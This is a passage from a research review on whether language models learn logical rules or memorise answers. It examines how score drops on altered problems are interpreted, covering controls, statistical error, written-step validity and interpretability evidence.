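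A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To work out the answer, the network has to identify the mentor first, but it could recall a memorised answer without doing so. When Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from the network's activations, it also became worse at giving memorised wrong answers. So memorisation partly relied on the same steps as reasoning, and a recalled answer in these small networks did not show that the rule was missing.

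Memorised facts can also help reasoning. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), more rote practice of one relation raised accuracy from 14% to 36% on questions that combined it with another relation.

### Newer models

Xie and colleagues give results for several models on Knights and Knaves puzzles, as the share solved:

| Model | 2 people | 5 people | 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
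| OpenAI o1 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before reinforcement learning | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

These results are from early 2025, and not all are reliable. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* gives o1 a score of 0.86 on eight-person puzzles and 0.67 on 18-person puzzles. The model version, prompt or answer format probably differed, since the logic can't explain a gap between 0.20 and 0.86. The puzzles are still used as training material. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) chose them partly because they were unlikely to be in the original training data. That assumption is less safe now because the puzzle set has been public since 2024.

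Other puzzles were still difficult for leading models later in 2025. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), OpenAI's o3 solved 89 of 149 puzzles and GPT-4o solved 44.

*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tests recall separately from accuracy by giving a model the first 40% of a familiar riddle's words and checking whether it can complete the text. All nine models completed the one that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears". Models that completed more riddles also solved more of the familiar ones, with a rank correlation of 0.88, which the paper takes as a sign of retrieval rather than reasoning. But stronger models may both remember more text and reason better, so a correlation across nine models can't separate retrieval from reasoning. A more direct test would compare the same model's accuracy on altered versions of riddles it can complete and riddles it can't.

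## From inconsistent answers to a failure to generalise: the argument examined

When BERT's scores dropped on changed problems in 2022, Yuan and colleagues concluded that it had failed to generalise the logic rules it had learned. Many later papers draw the same conclusion from the same kind of drop, often in a single sentence. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The model scores high on the original problems.
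2. The changed problems call for the same rule.
3. Everything else the changed problems demand is within the model's reach.
4. A model that had the rule would score as well on the changed problems as on the originals.
5. The drop in score exceeds noise.

Therefore, the model did not generalise the rule.

Any one of these premises can be false while the other four are true. Most of the disagreement is about premises 3 and 4, because they depend on what it means for a network to "have" a rule.

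### How high is a high score?

A model that gets 55% of the original true-or-false problems right is barely beating the 50% expected from guessing. Its score has little room to fall, so a small drop on the changed problems is no evidence about generalisation. Premise 1 excludes such cases by requiring a high score on the original problems. That score is also supposed to show that the model can read the problems and gets the logic right at least in familiar cases.

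A high score on a deduction test may show neither learned rules nor memorisation. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B, on problems in the style of PrOntoQA. In an early version, every false query asked about a category that appeared nowhere in the premises. A program that answered "true" whenever the queried word appeared in the premises got all 800 problems right, and Qwen scored 99.8%. The researchers then rewrote the problems so that every queried category appeared in the premises. Qwen's score fell to 73.6%, while Gemma scored 98.9%.

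If a model solved the original problems by looking for certain words, it had no rule to generalise. A defender of the argument could say this strengthens the conclusion, but the drop in score would then show that the original score was never evidence of a rule, not that a learned rule failed to carry over. To tell these cases apart, researchers can run the best simple shortcut they can find on the original problems, and count a model's score as high only if it is well above the shortcut's. On JustLogic, a model would have to score well above 79.6%, rather than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

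### Whether the changed problems need the same rule

Putting "not" in a query adds a step. To label "A raven cannot fly" False, a solver has to use modus ponens to prove that ravens can fly, then reverse the answer. The BERT classifier that got only 9.34% of the negated queries right may have done the first step correctly, so its failure is good evidence about how it handles "not" in queries but almost no evidence about whether it can apply modus ponens.

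No two problems have exactly the same requirements, so premise 2 only has to hold for the rule in question. A program can check this by recomputing the label after the change and listing the mandatory steps of both versions under the same inference rules. If the rule is mandatory in both, the comparison is fair with respect to that rule. Any step that is mandatory only in the changed version could also explain the drop.

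Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, keep the rule fixed by pairing problems. They used 214 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. In one, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. Both answers come from (a − b − c) × d. They asked models to write down this expression for the first problem and then use it to solve the second.

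Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored about the same when they solved the second problem directly (91.6% and 90.2%). When they had to use the expression they had written, Qwen3-32B scored 86.9% and Qwen3-8B scored 72.0%. The two models differed clearly in how well they could state a rule and reuse it, even though their scores on ordinary questions were similar.

### Failures that have nothing to do with the rule

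*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. For example, babies drop their toys without appearing to worry about gravity, but this may be only because they have poor control of their hands. In psychologists' experiments, babies looked longer at objects floating in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface, as if surprised.

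Firestone argues that machines deserve equally careful tests. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) agree in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, but they define competence without the word "knowledge". For them, it is the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. They observe that researchers often explain away a language model's successes but seldom its failures.

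One of their examples is a dispute about letter-string analogies, where a model has to work out how one string of letters was changed and change another in the same way. Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a shuffled one. One group of researchers concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting the positions of letters, which the models did poorly unless they could run code. If the second group is right, premise 3 fails, and the drop in performance is evidence about the models' counting.

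Some researchers reject the distinction for language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Roni Katzir, a linguist, who argues that when these models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". Katzir reasons that people can recover from a slip if they have more time, but that extra time doesn't help a model. This fairly describes models that answer at once, but not those that can write out their steps. Distractors lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score by more than 21 points with reasoning off and by less than 3 with it on.

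A larger dispute over premise 3 began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which gave five reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, even though most had plenty of room left, and the paper took this as a sign of a fundamental limit. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the models had only failed to write out very long solutions. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves disks of different sizes between three pegs, N disks take 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The reply argued that the models understood the method because they could write a short program that solves the puzzle.

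This reply is weaker than it looks. A model could recall the program, because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are all over the internet. The reply also acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, well short of their length limits, and it gives no direct evidence for its suggestion that they had decided to stop. But the original conclusion is also insecure, because eight disks take 255 moves, and a solver that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete only about 8% of such puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a more useful experiment, in which some failures remained even after the puzzles were split into smaller, independent parts to reduce the output needed at once.

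A good control for premise 3 keeps the extra demand and removes the rule. For negated queries, researchers could state "Alice is smart" and ask whether Alice is not smart, a question that needs no deduction. A model that answers these look-up questions correctly but fails on negated deductions can evidently handle "not" in a query. Researchers can also change how the model answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can't reply in the format a test requires but may still show the relevant ability in the probabilities it assigns to different completions.

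Barman and colleagues' experiment would have benefited from such a control. Qwen3-32B wrote the correct expression for 191 of the 214 problems. It then solved 181 of the partner problems when these contained ordinary numbers, but only 90 when the researchers extended the range. They interpreted the drop as a failure to follow the rule reliably, but someone with the right formula can still make mistakes in long multiplication. Giving the model a calculator would have shown how many of the errors were in arithmetic.

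### Does having a rule mean making no mistakes?

For some researchers, premise 4 is true almost by definition. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that deduction leaves no room for errors, so AI developers should aim for models that are right on every well-formed problem. They call this exact learning, a term they take from the computer scientist Dana Angluin. Ordinary training aims for a low average error on problems from some sampler. Exact learning aims for a low value of

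L* = the highest probability of a wrong answer on any single problem.

If a model always gives the same answer to the same problem, L* is 0 when every answer is right and 1 when even one is wrong.

György and colleagues trained a Transformer on RP problems from SimpleLogic with written forward-chaining steps. It scored 100% on new RP problems and 99.9% on LP problems, but they still describe the result as not exact. They have good reasons to be strict. Nobody knows which problems users will bring, and a low average error on problems from one sampler guarantees little about problems from another. Even a rare mistake can be unacceptable if it is catastrophic. Allowing any errors would also require someone to decide which ones are acceptable.

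However, exactness has two serious drawbacks as a test of whether a model has learned a rule. First, L* is the same for a model that gets one of SimpleLogic's roughly 10³⁶⁰ problems wrong as for a model that gets them all wrong. Second, exactness is practically impossible to confirm by testing. Even for comparing two 32-bit numbers, a full check would take 2⁶⁴ questions, or about 18 billion billion. If a model makes no mistakes on 1,000 problems drawn at random from a sampler, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate on that sampler's problems is below about 0.3%. György and colleagues acknowledge that verification is difficult and suggest looking for ways to prove correctness from a model's weights. They present exactness mainly as a goal for developers, and it makes more sense as a goal than as a definition of having a rule.

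People would also fail their standard. The three computer science students who took RobustLR's tests scored 0.88 on small edits to "and", "or" and "not", but nobody concluded that they didn't know what "and" means. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting near-perfect accuracy from models while ignoring the mistakes people make. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias anthropofabulation.

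Comparisons with people also have to be fair in other ways. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had not. Andrew Lampinen later repeated the test with a few examples in the prompt, and the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen.

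Fair tests can also confirm that an ability is missing. Firestone describes an experiment in which nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People find that judgement trivial. Because people and networks both chose between only two answers, Firestone thinks the difference between them is real.

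Premise 4 also fails if something inside the network interferes with the rule. Researchers trained Transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. According to Millière and Rathkopf, these networks developed a general method while they still held memorised answers, and their test scores stayed low until later training removed those answers. Similarly, Du and colleagues' networks added correctly in their middle layers but then gave a memorised wrong answer.

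So premise 4 is too strong. A weaker version is that a model with the rule would score nearly as well and its mistakes would look like slips. *Just aware enough* (2026) quotes a definition by Harding and Sharadin that fits this version: a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". The definition requires reliability but not perfection, and it excludes success by luck or memorisation.

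The pattern of errors helps to tell slips from a missing rule. Slips should become gradually more common as problems get longer, but they should not push a score below chance, and scores on the negated queries did fall below chance. Barman and colleagues expect a model that has a rule to get worse gradually, and they take a sudden collapse as a sign that the rule is missing. But a network that answers directly has a limited number of layers, and running out of them could also cause a sudden collapse.

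The best control for premise 4 is a score from a solver known to have the rule. Researchers can give both versions of the problems to people, or train a second model on both. If this solver also loses 10 points on the changed problems, a 10-point drop in the model under test is not evidence that it lacks the rule.

### How large the drop has to be

The same drop can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many individual answers changed. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems and 70 of their changed versions. The standard error of the drop is

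√(lost + gained − (lost − gained)² / n) / n,

where n is the number of problems, "lost" counts those solved only in the original version and "gained" those solved only in the changed one. If the model loses 12 and gains 2, the standard error is 3.6 points, so a drop of 10 points is very unlikely to be chance. If it loses 25 and gains 15, the standard error is 6.2 points. The drop is then only 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about 2. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of paired comparison when two models answer the same questions, and it works equally well for two versions of a problem.

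Results from several versions of one problem are not independent. If a model answers four paraphrases of each question the same way, 400 answers to 100 questions contain no more information than 100 answers, and a standard error calculated from all 400 would be half its true size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. It also cites an analysis which found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. For models whose answers vary between runs, researchers also need the rerun baseline, for the same reasons as with LiMem.

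Training is another source of variation. Enström and colleagues' reproduction of the LP-trained BERT scored about 26 points higher than the original on one-step RP problems. Testing one trained network on thousands of problems measures that network precisely, but finding out what the method usually produces requires several training runs.

Despite this variation, the LP-trained BERT is one of the better cases for the argument. Its accuracy on two-step problems fell from almost perfect to 53.0% when only the sampler changed. It could still read the new problems, since it got nearly all look-up questions right, and the capacity proof rules out too few layers as the cause. Occasional slips are also unlikely to explain a score so close to guessing.

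### Why consistent success doesn't prove a rule

Consistent answers do not prove that a model has learned a rule, either. Barman and colleagues explain why with a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein's work. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their past sums fit ordinary addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives x + y when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 68 + 57, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5, and the person's past answers do not settle which operation they meant.

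Barman and colleagues compare training examples to those past sums. Success on them, or on any further finite test, is consistent with many rules that differ on other cases. They argue that appealing to a network's general tendency to add raises the same doubt, since a tendency to add and a tendency to "quadd" look the same on every case so far. In their view, building a preference for the right rule into the network doesn't remove the doubt in general either. Kripke's answer was that a use of a word is correct if it survives correction by a community of speakers. Barman and colleagues reply that a model in a test faces only a fixed record of past judgements.

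Part of this puzzle doesn't arise for deduction tests. A logic program fixes the correct answer to every problem, including those nobody has written down, so there is no doubt about which rule the test targets. The network's weights also largely determine how it would answer each problem. But nobody can test the network on every problem, and this practical difficulty affects the tests that Barman and colleagues propose as much as those they criticise.

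György and colleagues quantify this difficulty. Suppose two candidate rules give different answers to a random problem with probability ε. They prove that any learner given fewer than 1/(2ε) random examples has at least a 1 in 4 chance of failing to identify at least one of the two rules when that rule produced the answers. A researcher inferring a model's rule from its answers is in the same position as the learner. For example, the rules "the first number is larger" and "the first number is at least as large" differ on random 32-bit numbers only when the two numbers are equal, so ε is 1 in 2³², and the researcher would need about two billion random questions.

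A researcher who has thought of both rules can tell them apart with one question that uses two equal numbers, whereas a million more random problems might never do so. This is a strong argument for tests that change one thing at a time. Success on such tests eliminates specific rivals, such as counting the rules or ignoring "not", but it doesn't prove that the model has the right rule, because the model may be using another rule that nobody has thought of.

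### Evidence from written steps

If a model's answers alone can't decide the matter, its written reasoning is an obvious second source of evidence. Nwadike and colleagues say the steps should be valid, meaning that each is correct under the rules of the problem and all of them fit together, and faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model relied on. A program can check validity in logic and arithmetic. To test faithfulness, researchers change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes as expected.

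Barman and colleagues' results show how much checking validity can add. They gave models a step-by-step procedure for adding two numbers one digit at a time and asked for the state after every step. On five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those also had every intermediate state correct. The other 66 correct sums are not evidence that the model carried out the procedure. They don't show that it can't add, either, because Qwen may have found the sum in its usual way and made mistakes writing out the unfamiliar steps. With 35-digit numbers, Qwen's accuracy on the sums fell from 90% to 39%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to 0%.

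Faithfulness is harder to establish. Critics cite experiments in which models gave the same answer after researchers had shortened their reasoning or put errors into it, which suggests that the models did not fully rely on what they had written. Nwadike and colleagues reply that researchers should measure faithfulness and train models to improve it, not give up on written reasoning. This is sensible, but the tests can mislead in both directions. For example, a model that notices an inserted error and corrects it will also give the same answer, even though it is using its written steps carefully.

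Models can also give a rule to explain their answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares the rules that people and models give for visual puzzles. The researchers had to classify these rules by hand. They also had no rules from people who answered incorrectly, so they couldn't check whether those people had found the right rule but misapplied it.

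### Evidence from inside the network

Kean and Boix-Adsera looked for the part of a network that logical inference depends on. Their 10,720 problems each have one if-then rule, one fact and one conclusion, and the model answers 1 for valid or 2 for invalid. Half are valid, and the other half include classic fallacies, such as concluding that a pink desk is cool because all cool desks are pink.

At each layer, Qwen3-8B represents a word as a list of 4,096 numbers. The researchers searched for a small number of directions in this space that preserved the model's answers when everything else was replaced with average values. In a middle layer, two directions were enough for Qwen and one for Gemma. With only these left, the models still got about 96% to 99% of the logic problems right, including those with made-up words and new phrasings, but did much worse on factual questions, word recall and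 arithmetic. When the researchers removed only these directions, the models' accuracy fell to about 50% on logic and hardly changed on the other tasks.

This is better evidence than a probe that only reads information from the network, because the researchers changed the activations and saw the answers change. It also shows that these judgements did not depend on particular words. It is much less certain that the researchers found the mechanism for logical reasoning. The layers before the chosen one ran normally, and by about that point a simple classifier could already tell valid arguments from invalid ones. One or two directions may therefore carry the result from those earlier layers rather than do the reasoning.

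The directions didn't simply carry the choice between "1" and "2", since removing them barely affected factual questions with the same two answers. In Qwen's final layers, however, the method did find directions that simply carried that choice. The results on multi-step PrOntoQA problems are also a bad sign for the broader claim, because performance fell both when only the logic directions were kept and when they were removed. The study covers two small models that made single inferences with reasoning switched off.

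Finding forward chaining inside a model doesn't rule out other explanations that fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that several algorithms could fit the same network.

Finding that a model uses a method other than forward chaining doesn't show that it hasn't learned the rule, either. Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism to assume that a model lacks an ability if it doesn't work the way people do. They care whether the method is general, which an unfamiliar way of adding may be but a table of memorised sums is not. By that standard, a network that first merges "A gives B" and "B gives C" into "A gives C" has an acceptable method of deduction.

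### From small encoders to current models

Results from BERT don't transfer directly to the models people use now. BERT was trained on labels from one or two samplers and answered without writing out any steps. Current models have been trained on far more varied text and can write as many steps as a problem requires. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) found that awkward test formats lowered scores most for models that were small or had little training. A large drop in a small model's score may therefore reflect the test format more than a failure to learn the rule, and the same change may have little effect on a larger model.

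Work on maths word problems shows how quickly such a finding can become outdated. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) used templates to generate many versions of GSM8K problems, and found that adding one clause could lower accuracy by up to 65%. According to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, they argued that such drops from irrelevant information suggest that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. In 2026 Golsefid tested four models on the 100 problems behind those templates. Only the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, the kind of small model that was common in 2024, collapsed when the problems contained distracting text. The original drops may have been real, but they were not a lasting property of language models.

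György and colleagues wrote in 2025 that newer models usually no longer show the failures researchers have reported, but that researchers keep finding new failures of the same kind, so the improvements may be local. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), lists sensitivity to the order and framing of information across many kinds of task. Most of the failures it collects come from earlier models, though, so researchers need to test for each one again before attributing it to a current model. The controls carry over to new models better than the scores do, because researchers can generate the same kinds of problem for any model.

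### From synthetic problems to ordinary reasoning

In ordinary reasoning, people leave out most of their premises. György and colleagues point out that anyone told "all buildings have windows" would conclude that a house has windows, without being told that a house is a building. A synthetic test would normally label that conclusion Unknown. A perfect score on such tests shows that a model can stick to the stated premises, which is useful for reading a contract or a tax rule, but not that it can supply the right unstated ones.

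Translating ordinary language into logic is a separate skill, and often the harder one. György and colleagues cite a 2025 system that correctly translated mathematical statements into formal language 76% of the time for familiar kinds and 46% for unfamiliar ones. Reasoners also have prior beliefs about ordinary statements. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites work that found content effects in many inference rules of propositional logic, not only in syllogisms and the card task.

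A failure on synthetic problems doesn't necessarily mean a failure in ordinary reasoning either. A model that loses track of invented names like "wumpus" may have no trouble with the same argument about cats. Researchers can check this by writing the same logical forms in both kinds of language and comparing the model's answers pair by pair. ContextHub made a similar comparison, and a test with symbols alone would have overestimated how well its two largest models reasoned in plain English.
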